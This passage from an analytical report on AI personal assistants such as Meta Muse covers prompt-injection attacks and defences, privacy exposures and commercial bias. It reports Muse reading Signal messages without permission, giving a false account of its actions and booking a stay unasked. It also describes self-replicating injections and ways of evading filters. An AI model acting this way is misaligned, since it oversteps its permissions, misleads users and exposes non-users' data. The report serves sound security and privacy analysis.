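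A prompt injection could also spread by itself from one assistant to the next. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI's automated attack system found injections that simulated agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI compared them to a computer worm and saw no effect outside the simulation. Whether such a worm would spread depends on two numbers. If each affected assistant writes to $k$ others, and a share $q$ of those copies the text onwards, the outbreak grows when

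$$k \times q > 1.$$

At $q = 3\%$, each assistant would have to reach at least 34 others, which is a lot when most people's contacts have no assistant. But $q$ is the rate for one particular message, and a message that works on one assistant may well work on most others that use the same model. At $q = 50\%$, each assistant would have to reach only three others. Cross reports that OpenAI plans to train future models not to copy such text, while outside commentators also want limits on which agents can write and send.

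### Training, filters and watching models

The most direct defence is to train the model to resist. For its Atlas AI browser, OpenAI trained language models to act as attackers and look for injections that work over long tasks. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, each new class of successful attack was then used to train the agent. This makes attacks fail more often without the user noticing any difference, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will resist attacks the automated attackers didn't find. Training can also go too far, and a model that has learned to ignore instructions in email may also ignore information the user needs, such as an airline's deadline.

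Filters are separate programs, usually smaller models, that inspect text on its way into or out of the main model. Muse has several. Sheasha says they run outside the part of the computer where the agent works, so an agent under attack can't easily switch them off. Filters can catch known kinds of attack cheaply. But Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that an attacker can disguise an instruction as a puzzle or a role-play that the main model can decode but a small filter can't. A filter as capable as the main model would miss fewer attacks but make every request slower and more expensive.

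False alarms do more harm than they seem to, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary messages. Suppose an assistant reads 200 items a day and its filter wrongly flags one in 200, so the user gets about one false alarm a day. If two real attacks arrive in a year and the filter catches both, more than 99% of the alarms are false, and the user will probably have learned to dismiss them by the time a real attack comes.

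A watching model judges what the agent is about to do, instead of what it has read. In an early test of this idea, Sahana Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta combined a filter with a model that checked whether an agent was still pursuing the user's goal. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article on their system, reports that the two together cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.7%. The test was done in 2025 with weaker models and a fixed set of attacks, so it shows little about today's assistants except that the combination can help a great deal.

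Muse's version is the Sentinel. An attacker who has fooled Muse still has to get past the Sentinel, though it also means more prompts and some delay for the user. As in the keyboard sale, its weak point is a policy that covers too much. If a user has allowed automatic replies to email, a reply containing a bank statement may match that policy unless something also checks the reply's contents.

Companies describe these defences as layers, and it is tempting to multiply their failure rates. Let $M$ be the event that the model follows the injected text, $F$ that the filter misses it, and $E$ that the watching model lets the action out. The chance of harm from one attack is

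$$P(\text{harm}) = P(M) \times P(F \mid M) \times P(E \mid M, F).$$

If three layers of defence fail 3%, 10% and 10% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, 0.03% of attacks get through, or 3 in 10,000. In practice, a message plausible enough to fool the model is more likely than most to fool a filter built in a similar way, so layers help most when they work differently from each other. If the filter misses half of the messages that fool the model, and the action matches a standing permission, 1.5% of attacks get through, which is 50 times as many.

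### Isolated workspaces

Isolation limits what an attacker can reach when an attack succeeds. Sheasha explains that Muse works in a sealed-off part of its user's cloud computer, and that an attacker who fully controls that part still does not control the rest of the machine. The model never sees the user's passwords, so injected text cannot make it reveal them.

An isolated workspace can protect other users and the company's systems well, but it gives much less protection to the mail and chats that the assistant needs for its work, because these have to be inside the workspace. The agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues ran on isolated machines and still leaked email through the chat.

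Isolation also depends on ordinary software being free of serious flaws. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports a laboratory demonstration by the security firm NebuSec, in which a web page that Muse opened could copy and alter the user's conversations and memories with no approval prompt. The researchers then combined flaws in the browser and the operating system to take over the user's whole cloud machine, including the stored credentials and the Sentinel. They did not reach other users' machines.

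The takeover used familiar kinds of software flaws, which a company can fix permanently, unlike a model's openness to persuasion. NebuSec says that Muse's team fixed everything before publication, though Meta had not confirmed this when The Hacker News published its report on 21 November. As with a prompt injection, the user would have seen nothing. The demonstration also shows that the security of a safeguard running on the same machine as the agent depends on how well the two are isolated from each other.

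### Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause

The defences so far try to detect an attack or contain it. Another approach is to build the assistant so that untrusted text can't determine its actions, even when a model is completely fooled. In the Dual LLM design, one model plans the task and has the tools but never receives untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text and can fill in a value, such as a flight time. Ordinary software passes the value along without showing it to the planning model. A later design, CaMeL, adds software that tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against rules before a tool uses it. GAAP, an execution environment described in the next section, puts comparable limits on personal data.

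In the bank statement example, the planning model would have received only the request to list emails that need a reply. Its plan would have contained no step for finding statements or sending anything, and no wording in the email could have added one. This guarantee is much stronger than a low failure rate because it holds even for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it depends on correct software and sensible rules.

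It also removes much of the agent loop's usefulness, because results can no longer change the plan. If the airline's email says that passengers must rebook through a partner's website, an assistant with a fixed plan has to stop and ask. An attacker can't add a step but may still supply a false price or arrival time, which the assistant will use as it carries out the plan. Sophos calls both designs promising but says that no mainstream agent software has adopted them.

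OpenAI offers a simpler restriction for ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode, which protects users by limiting some functions. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the mode in February 2026, together with "Elevated Risk" labels that warn users before actions such as opening outside links. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that in November researchers found a way around the mode that exposed a user's entire chat history, and that OpenAI issued a patch. Such a restriction has to cover every route by which data can leave, and it is easy to overlook one in a product as large as ChatGPT.

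### How often attacks succeed

Published results have improved, but they differ sharply between direct attacks, where the hostile text comes through the chat, and indirect ones, where it comes through a web page, email or tool. Indirect attacks matter far more for a personal assistant, because the person in the chat is normally the user. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had few failures on direct attacks and more on those that came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

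The gap between direct and indirect attacks remained in the next generation of models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures of 7 October, which were 99.99% robustness against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If these are the percentages of attacks that failed, indirect attacks succeeded almost 290 times as often as direct ones.

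A rate like this is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $q = 2.87\%$, that comes to 25% after 10 attempts, about 50% after 24 and 95% after 100, and an attacker can easily send 100 emails. The calculation may overstate the risk to one user, since a model that resists an attack once may resist it every time. But it may understate the risk to users as a group, because an attacker can test messages on their own copy of the assistant and send everyone else only the one that worked.

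Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, therefore calls 99% "a failing grade" for security software. He does see an advantage in a central service like OpenAI's, which can watch for new attacks across all its users and block them quickly. This shortens how long an attack works but doesn't protect the first people it hits.

The 97.13% figure is also for one model, not a finished assistant such as a dot, which may run on other models. The further checks around a dot's model should lower the rate of harm, but its access to real accounts makes each successful attack more damaging. NebuSec's demonstration and the Lockdown Mode bypass are independent evidence from the second half of 2026, but each shows only that one route existed, not how often attacks would succeed.

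### Whether the problem can be removed

The companies do not promise a solution to prompt injection. Meta says in its safety report that Muse Spark, the model behind Muse, is susceptible to prompt injection by attackers who adapt to its defences, as are many comparable models. Sheasha expects attacks on Muse through the data it reads, and Meta pays up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful prompt injection that affects one user. OpenAI expects attackers to keep developing new methods. The companies' agreement carries some weight because any of them would gain a great deal from announcing a solution, although they also have some interest in presenting their failures as unavoidable.

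Even so, a developer can remove a whole class of harm from an assistant built for a single narrow task. An assistant with no way to send information out can't leak a bank statement, however well the attacker writes. If outside text can't add steps to the assistant's plan, it can't start a payment either. So "it can be reduced but not removed" is too broad, though it holds for an assistant that meets all three conditions and lets what it reads decide what it does next. Most of what people want from Muse and Dots fits that description.

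One compromise is to restrict the assistant's powers only when they become dangerous. Once the assistant has read a stranger's text, the software could require the user's approval before any private data leaves, even if standing permissions would otherwise allow it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that security measures like this reduce usability and add friction for the user. An assistant that reads email all day would ask for approval often. An attacker can also try to influence the approval request, since a fooled model may describe the leak as a routine reply. Ordinary software should therefore take the actual recipient and attachment from the tool call and show those to the user, rather than the model's summary of them.

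## What assistants do with personal data

Personal data can end up in the wrong place even when nobody attacks the assistant. An assistant with access to a mailbox collects facts about the user, draws conclusions from them and stores some of both in memory. It may use them months later in an unrelated task, or pass them to a shop or a colleague. The company that runs the assistant may also keep copies and train models on them. The user sees little of this. A mistake at one step can affect every later step.

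### One appointment in several settings

Nearly everything a personal assistant handles is private, and it still has to share some of it, so sorting information into private and public doesn't help it much. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more useful test called contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow by the norms of the setting it came from. Whether a flow is acceptable depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. A change in any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a breach. For example, patients expect a doctor to discuss their test results with a specialist, but not with their employer.

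Suppose a clinic emails a user to confirm an appointment with a cancer specialist at three on Tuesday, and the assistant reads the email through a connector.

| What the assistant does next | Who receives the information | Does it fit the norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the appointment to the user's own calendar | The user | Yes, the clinic sent the email for this |
| Tells a colleague that the user is busy at three | The colleague | Yes, people at work expect to know this |
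| Tells the colleague why | The colleague | No, unless the user wants it |
| Gives an airline the reason, to get a change fee waived | The airline | Only if the user chooses to |
| Saves "may have cancer" to memory | Any later task | Doubtful, since nobody told the assistant this |
| Leaves the email in data used to train models | The developer | No, unless the user agreed to it separately |

A rule that only specifies who may receive calendar information would treat "busy at three" and "seeing a cancer specialist at three" alike. It would either let an assistant tell a colleague about the user's medical appointment or stop it from telling that colleague the user is busy.

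The memory entry is an inference. The clinic's email doesn't mention a diagnosis, but the assistant may guess one from the appointment, a pharmacy receipt and a cancelled gym membership. If the user is only driving a parent to the clinic, the assistant has stored a false diagnosis for the user. If the user later asks for help with a life-insurance form, the assistant could enter its guess where the insurer expects the applicant's own answer.

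Contextual integrity is less helpful where norms have yet to form. People disagree about whether an assistant is more like a notebook or like a secretary whom another company employs. On the first view, nobody has received anything when the assistant reads the clinic's email, while on the second, someone else already has the patient's information. Norms also follow habit, so a company may create the norm that excuses a practice by getting enough people used to it. The test is more reliable for information flows that older norms already cover, such as health information reaching an employer.

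### Messages that Muse read without a connector

Connectors should make collection visible because the user picks which accounts to link, but Muse can also get personal data in other ways. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Muse reminded one employee to answer a sister's message on Signal, a messaging service with end-to-end encryption, meaning only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the messages. The employee called this "an extreme privacy violation", denied having given Muse access to other apps and did not recall being asked.

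A colleague then discovered that Muse's default set-up included permission to see notifications on Android phones. Signal's encryption doesn't protect message text shown in notifications, because the phone has to decrypt it first.

Paul worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to see if others could reproduce this. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility settings for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed Meta's connector tool and used permissions from the initial set-up. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* that the same requests failed on an iPhone.

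Unlike the employee, the testers asked for the messages, so their results show that Muse could reach Signal messages by these routes, but not how often it did so unprompted.

Meta disputes that any of this happened without permission. Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, reports the company's reply that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm the choice on a settings screen. Meta also said that its employees test different versions of Muse from the public one, which could explain why a colleague found notification access switched on by default. It explains less well how people at Signal and AI Now reproduced the access, because they presumably used the public version.

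Even if every user pressed "allow", most would be permitting much more than they expect. A phone or computer grants access by capability, such as seeing the screen, and the screen shows whatever the user opens. Someone who lets Muse see the screen to fill in a form also lets it see any message they open from their sister, who had no part in the decision.

Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine, had a similar experience in September. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Aten was messaging a podcast co-host about the new iPhones when Muse suggested turning the conversation into a column and offered to do the research. It also pointed out a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten remembers explicitly choosing not to let Muse see messages, and says that when asked, Muse gave a false account of what it had done.

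Nobody else can check what Aten chose during set-up. But Muse's suggestion matched a conversation from moments earlier and a real message from the editor, so it was probably not made up. Paul reports that the chats were in the Messages app on Aten's Mac, where the later tests also revealed a way to gain access. In November, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data.

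### Bank balances that may be invented

Other posts by Meta staff are harder to interpret. During a chat about weather and tides for fishing, Muse told one employee "BTW, two bank updates" and gave balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse or connected a bank account, and feared the figures were somebody else's. Colleagues got messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and orders they hadn't placed. Muse messaged one of them about a coffee table in what the employee called "not my conversation".

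Muse may have mixed up accounts and shown people each other's data, or the model may have invented ("hallucinated") the messages. Meta told Reuters that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations and that it had already dealt with them. Constantin describes a plausible explanation that a member of Meta's AI team gave colleagues. Built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and the model may invent something if it has nothing real to report. The team member added that these inventions tend to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security.

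Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but Paul, whose reporting Ma summarises, could not establish whether Muse was inventing the information or revealing other people's. Meta's explanation may well be right, but Meta would be responsible for a leak.

The exact cents prove nothing, because a language model can produce $2,722.58 as easily as a round number. But Meta could test the two balances against its own records. Suppose all of Muse's roughly 10 million downloads belonged to people with accounts at both banks, and that balances were spread evenly between zero and $10,000. Each balance could then take a million values, to the cent, which makes a trillion possible pairs. The chance that an invented pair matched some real user would be about

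$$\frac{10^7}{10^{12}} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

A coincidental match is more likely because real balances bunch together, but less likely because far fewer than 10 million people have connected both accounts. A match would therefore be strong evidence of a leak. Finding no match would be evidence against a leak, provided Meta's records covered every balance Muse had read.

Meta tells users that each agent's cloud computer is a separate virtual machine. This makes mix-ups between users less likely, but a system they share, such as the one that delivers notifications, could still send a message to the wrong person.

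Invented data also does harm. A person who reads about an order they never placed may cancel a bank card unnecessarily, and after a few such messages they may ignore a true one. Some of the odd purchases in the posts may also be real. One employee said that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, a claim that is easy to check against a bank statement.

### Shared chats that anyone could open

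The clearest exposure of Muse users' data came from the assistant's chat-sharing feature, not from a mistake by the model. Sharing a chat created a web page that anyone with the link could open. The security firm Claroc found a way to collect the links, and Meta paused the feature in October.

The weakness was in the addresses of shared chats. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, explains that Muse put the chat's title and a random code into the hostname, the part of a web address that identifies the computer to contact. An invented example from Claroc begins with "home-sale-budget", followed by eight random characters. But "a hostname is not a secret", as Claroc puts it. When someone opens such a link, the browser looks up the hostname in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and some companies archive these lookups to help investigate attacks and fraud. Claroc searched one commercial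 archive for Muse's domain and got a list of shared chats that people had opened, with their titles. Nobody could have guessed the random codes, but the archived hostnames included them.

Two reports differ on what the figure 6,800 counts. Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) summarizes the incident as researchers accessing 6,800 conversations. TechSpot's fuller account, *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026), reports that the firm Claroc found more than 6,800 link addresses and opened a few hundred of the pages. Most were unremarkable, but others included a small-business owner's loan application, a revenue review meant for a chief executive, and a property investor's report with addresses and mortgage amounts.

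The exposure is well established, because Claroc could open the pages in an ordinary browser without logging in. It found no evidence of misuse but couldn't tell whether anyone else had discovered the links. It also didn't ask the people concerned whom they had meant to share with, so some may have been happy for anyone to look.

Other companies have had similar trouble. In July 2026, 404 Media's *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* reported that chats shared by users of Anthropic's Claude were turning up in Google searches. IANS Research's *Claude Share Feature Allowed Chats to Appear in Search Results* (2026) says the pages lacked the tag used to request that search engines leave a page out, and mentions earlier exposures at OpenAI and xAI. Muse's site did include instructions for search engines and AI crawlers to stay away from shared chats, but these had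 no effect on archives that record lookups and never visit the pages. Requiring users to name the people who could open a page, and requiring those people to log in, would have prevented both kinds of exposure. It would also make sharing less convenient, which is presumably why companies prefer links.

Such a mistake does more harm with an assistant than with a chatbot, because a chat may contain whatever the assistant fetched from mail and files. One exposed page was a workplace calendar with the holiday dates of employees who may never have used Muse.

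### People who never signed up

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies, published from 2022 to September 2026, of assistants built for one person that come to involve others. It defines a non-user as someone who doesn't operate the assistant but is affected by it because it holds information about them, senses them in a shared space, or exposes them to its outputs or actions. Examples include a user's sister on Signal and a parent whose clinic visit ends up in the user's calendar.

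Part of the cause is technical. Chen and colleagues point out that the standard input format for models has one role for human speech, called "user", and that training usually rewards the model for satisfying that user. The format has no separate role for the user's friend, so the assistant may store the friend's secret as a fact for the user's benefit, or mistake something the friend says in the same room for the user's request. When people share an assistant, its memory can also expose one person's data to another.

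The review is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but it can't show how common such harm is. Chen and colleagues excluded 65 of the studies they read in full because these didn't trace a clear risk to the involvement of other people, so every remaining study describes such a risk. They also accepted risks that a study only anticipated or argued for.

Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that data about 3.9 billion Meta users could feed Muse's memory of friends, family and contacts, with no way for them to opt out. The 3.9 billion figure is roughly Meta's whole audience, not the number of people affected, and it leaves out people without a Meta account whose emails are in a connected mailbox.

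Avoiding assistants gives a person little protection once even a small share of other people use them. If one person in 100 has connected a mailbox to an assistant, and people choose assistants independently, then for someone who corresponds with 150 people, the chance that at least one of them has connected a mailbox is $1 - 0.99^{150}$, or about 78%. In reality, people who use assistants tend to know each other, so the chance is higher in some circles and lower in others.

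An opt-out would be difficult to build. To leave someone out, an assistant would have to recognise that person in every email, photo and passing mention, so the company would need to keep identifying details about people who want it to hold nothing about them. Restricting what the assistant keeps may be more practical. It could use a friend's allergy to choose a restaurant and then delete that detail, or label the entry so that other tasks can't use it. Chen and colleagues similarly call for designs that keep a boundary around each person's information.

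A more basic criticism is that an assistant may not serve its user's interests. In *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, suggests that Meta is marketing mass data collection as help. Schroeder also objects that the word "agent" may lead people to think Meta's assistant, Muse, has a duty to work in its user's best interest, when it has none.

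The amount of data Muse collects is weak evidence about Meta's motives, because any assistant that answers email has to read email. How Meta uses the data after a task is finished, including any use in advertising, which the next section covers, would be stronger evidence. The point about duty holds whatever Meta's motives are. A lawyer or an estate agent owes the client loyalty, and users may assume the same of software with a similar title. But loyalty to the user would not protect the user's friends, because a perfectly loyal assistant might use everything it knew about a friend to get its user a better deal from that friend.

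### Tracking each piece of data

The most thorough technical safeguard so far is GAAP, which Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) present in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*. This software sits between an agent and outside services and blocks any disclosure of private data that the user hasn't allowed. They designed it not to rely on the model's judgement, since the model may be mistaken or even under an attacker's control.

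In GAAP, the model writes a plan that refers to private data by name, such as "date of birth", without seeing the value. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. It attaches a label to each private item and copies the label to anything derived from it. Before a tool call $c$ goes out, GAAP works out the set $T(c)$ of private items that the call's content may derive from, and the set $R(c)$ of outside parties that would receive it. If $P$ is the set of item-and-recipient pairs that the user has approved, the call goes ahead only when

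$$(i, r) \in P \quad \text{for every } i \in T(c) \text{ and } r \in R(c).$$

If the user hasn't yet decided whether a piece of private data may go to a particular outside party, GAAP stops and asks a specific question, such as whether to send the contents of a named file to a named address. It saves the answer for next time. The model provider also counts as an outside party, so GAAP asks before the model sees private data.

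GAAP also logs every disclosure. Suppose an assistant gives an airline the user's passport number to check in, and the user later asks the assistant to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number. GAAP finds the earlier disclosure in the log, adds the passport label to the confirmation and asks the user before sending it.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack on each of 20 tasks. None got private data past GAAP, while all seven succeeded against an ordinary agent on at least some tasks. Two other defences, one of which used a second model to judge each tool call, each failed to stop five kinds of attack on some tasks. The study tested only seven kinds of attack, but GAAP's rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

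GAAP completed up to 10% fewer tasks than the ordinary agent in tests that assumed the user approved every disclosure. On two public sets of tasks, it also raised the cost of running the model from $28.25 to $80.78 and the average time per task from 28 seconds to 188. A three-minute wait hardly matters for a job that runs overnight, but someone booking a flight could miss the last seat. GAAP keeps most of the agent loop's usefulness because it lets the agent make a new plan after seeing results, unlike CaMeL, the design in the previous section that tracks where information came from.

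GAAP also asks the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, or 15 a day for someone who gives it ten tasks. Saved answers reduced the average from 3.8, and reduced one early task from 57 questions to seven. The average should keep falling as people repeat similar tasks. But GAAP guarantees only that disclosures match what the user approved, so it does little to protect a user who has stopped reading the questions.

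GAAP also tracks where a text came from but not how much it reveals. "Busy at three" and "seeing a cancer specialist at three" both derive from the calendar entry for the clinic appointment, so they would carry the same label. If the user lets the assistant tell a colleague about being busy, the saved permission would also cover a later message that gives the reason. In the language of contextual integrity, GAAP checks the recipient and the item, but not the level of detail or the terms of sharing. A developer could store the time and the reason as separate items, but someone would have to plan a similar split for every kind of data.

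Stanley and colleagues note that GAAP also doesn't protect anything the user types directly into a request, and doesn't stop an attacker from making the agent cause harm without disclosing data, such as by deleting a file. The user makes every decision, so if a friend's diagnosis is in the mailbox, GAAP asks the user whether to share it and doesn't tell the friend.

### Keeping the company out

GAAP can run on the user's own computer. Muse and Dots run on their companies' machines, where an employee or an intruder with enough access could in principle read what the assistant reads. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory of a running program with a key the machine's operator can't obtain. It also signs a statement of exactly which software is running, a step called attestation. The user's phone can check this statement and refuse to send data if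 the software isn't the version the company published for outsiders to inspect.

Meta's assurance about virtual machines neither confirms nor refutes reports that Muse launched without confidential computing. A virtual machine separates one user from another, but the company that runs the underlying computer can normally still look inside. Meta could settle the matter by publishing its software and letting users' devices verify it.

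Confidential computing would not have prevented the cases above either, because it protects data from the operator of the machine, not from the assistant's own actions. Muse had permission to see notifications, so it would still have read the Signal message, and anyone could still have opened the shared chats. Stanley and colleagues make the same distinction for systems that keep an assistant's memory private from whoever runs the model. These systems protect data while the model works with it, but not once the agent puts it in an email. They and GAAP each protect data in ways the other doesn't, so an assistant could use both.

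### Training, deletion and revoked access

A user who lets an assistant read their mail to rebook a flight has agreed to that access. Training future models on the same mail sends it to new recipients on new terms, so training needs a separate control. If one switch controlled both, people would have to accept training to get their flight rebooked. Turning off training doesn't clear the assistant's memory or stop the company from keeping logs, so users need a third control over how long the company stores their data. The section on regulators covers the duties that data protection law also imposes here.

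Training is also the hardest use to reverse. A company can delete an email from its files, but a model trained on that email has no separate record of it to remove. The company would have to retrain the model without the email, or use methods that try to remove the email's influence and are difficult to verify. Most emails leave little trace in a large model, though models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word.

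Revoking the assistant's access to an account similarly stops it only from fetching more data. Copies of the clinic's email may already be in the conversation history, a summary, a log and a file on the assistant's cloud computer, and the company has to know where they all are to delete them. Inferences are the easiest to miss, because software that searches for copies of the email won't find "may have cancer", which contains none of its text. Labels like GAAP's would help, since they record what each piece of text derives from.

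Changing a setting cannot retrieve data that has left the company. GAAP lets users revoke a permission at any time, but its log keeps the earlier disclosure, even one that the user approved "just once", because the recipient still has the information. Users can see in the log whom to ask for deletion. An airline may have to comply, but a colleague who has read about the cancer specialist will still know after deleting the message.

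## Biased advice, flattery and emotional reliance

An assistant can keep its user's data safe and still use that data for somebody else's benefit. It may recommend a hotel that pays a commission, praise a bad business plan because people like praise, or start conversations to increase the company's count of daily users. This can happen without an attack or a breach of permissions, and the user may be happy with the result.

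### Approval, sales and the user's interests

One cause of all these problems is that companies improve their assistants by what they can measure. Talebirad and colleagues distinguish the user's immediate evaluation of an action, $R$, from the user's later judgement of whether it helped them, $U$. A company can record $R$ within seconds, as a rating or an accepted suggestion, but $U$ may take months to form and usually nobody records it. Training an assistant to raise $R$ may therefore succeed without raising $U$. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Time spent with the assistant is also an unreliable measure, since a long conversation may mean that the user enjoyed it or that the assistant repeatedly failed at a task, such as changing a flight.

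Sales can pull an assistant further from the user's interests. Suppose it compares two vacuum cleaners at $200, and A is worth $5 more to the user than B. The company earns a 4% fee, or $8, if the user buys B and nothing if the user buys A. If the software ranks products by their value to the user, $v$, plus $w$ times the company's fee, $f$, it picks B when

$$w(f_B - f_A) > v_A - v_B,$$

which here means any $w$ above 0.625. No engineer has to write $w$ into the software. If the company tries several versions of the ranking and keeps whichever brings in the most money, the surviving version may behave as though someone had. One user can't notice a $5 loss, but over ten million such purchases it comes to $50 million.

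### Options the user never sees

A shopper can scroll past the sponsored results on a search engine, but an assistant may show only a handful of products or simply buy one. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, describes shopping instructions that the marketing firm Profound says it extracted from Muse in September. The instructions are to put saving the shopper money first, discard anything priced outside the normal range for its category, fill the top five places from well-known merchants, and check at most three shops on the open web.

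Profound sells software that tracks how AI agents treat brands, so it gains if brands worry about this. It cautions that the file may have changed since. Profound also ran 50 shopping requests through one Muse account. Typically, Meta's own catalogue returned about 60 products and the browser found four more. Muse showed the user six of these and left out more than 90%. Four of the six usually came from the browser, which counts against the suspicion that Muse simply promotes Meta's catalogue, although users can buy only catalogue items inside the chat.

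Nothing in the file suggests that a merchant paid for its place. Preferring familiar shops and filtering out suspiciously low prices both protect people from scams. But the price filter also removes a new firm's real bargain, and users can't object if they never learn of it.

The assistant's questions can also steer a purchase. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this with simulated shoppers. An assistant that asks which features someone wants in a phone, but not how long they plan to keep it, may make an expensive model look like the obvious choice, even if everything it says is true. The simulation shows how such steering could work, but not how real shoppers respond.

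### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

A company that runs a model can easily steer it with instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which researchers nudged 23 frontier models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it. The new study repeated the test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and added four prompts that an ordinary user could type to counter the nudge. The most effective prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for the open-source models, equivalent to a fall from 47% to 1%, and to zero for the two OpenAI models.

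Users can guard against biased advice by asking for a table of the options, which takes about thirty tokens. The table would show a cheaper flight that the assistant had obscured. This works less well when the assistant books while the user is asleep, because nobody is there to ask. The software could instead produce the table before every sizeable purchase and attach it to the approval prompt.

AI assistants can also steer people's choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an eBook from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or an AI shopping assistant. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so differences in quality can't explain the results. Participants chose sponsored books substantially more often when the assistant actively promoted them than when the search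 page gave them a good position.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Those the assistant had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep it. Perhaps the sponsored books were about as good as the others, but the measure is also too coarse to detect some losses. Someone who was steered to a book worth $4 to them, but would otherwise have chosen one worth $8, would keep either book rather than take $1, even though the steering left them with $4 less in value.

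Sellers can influence an assistant without its developer's help. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reviews experiments in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and wording shifted agents' choices in large and predictable ways. In one bargaining simulation, sellers' agents got higher prices when instructed to open with an anchor, a first figure that pulls later offers towards it. In another study, sellers planted text that made AI search tools promote their products and discredit competitors. Each seller had a reason to do this, but as more did, the tools recommended every product less often and all the sellers ended up worse off.

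*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that signs of authority, marketing language and claims of popularity made models' shopping recommendations less reliable. So an assistant with no commercial bias of its own may still pass on the biases of the pages it reads.

Most of these experiments tested models rather than finished products. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that earlier work mostly used queries invented by researchers and sent them directly to the models instead of through the interfaces consumers use. A company's instructions and filters could weaken or strengthen the steering in its product.

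### What the companies say about advertising

Muse had no advertising at its launch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and Meta says it doesn't share Muse users' conversations, or the data on their cloud computers, with its advertising systems. But since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its older chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the ads and recommendations people see in their feeds (Roytburg, 2025). People who use both could easily confuse the two policies.

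Even if Meta keeps its promise about advertising, it will still have a reason to steer users' purchases, because it plans to take a cut of them. On an earnings call on 21 October, Zuckerberg said Meta would try to make money from Muse "somewhat sooner" than from its earlier products because of the cost of computing. Sunny K S reports in *Meta's Muse AI* that Zuckerberg expects businesses to pay the fees. A company that earns from sales makes more money when a user buys a new product, even if the best advice is to repair the old one.

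OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports a goal of $100 billion by 2030. Only the Free and Go plans carry ads. Dots are on more expensive plans, so their users don't currently see any.

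OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, appear below answers with a label, and do not influence the answers. Advertisers don't see conversations, but if personalisation is on, OpenAI may use past chats and memory to choose an ad. The rules for ordering ads have already changed. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said in February that the most relevant ad would come first, while the current help page says that the order depends on both relevance and advertisers' bids.

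Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in September 2025, ChatGPT ranked merchants selling the same product partly by whether they had enabled it. Those merchants paid OpenAI a fee on purchases, and Mass Market Retailers' *OpenAI introduces 4% fee on e-commerce sales* later put the fee at 4% for purchases through ChatGPT. OpenAI could fairly argue that shoppers like an easy checkout, so a ranking that favours it may serve both them and the company. An outsider can't tell from the ranking whose interest OpenAI had in mind.

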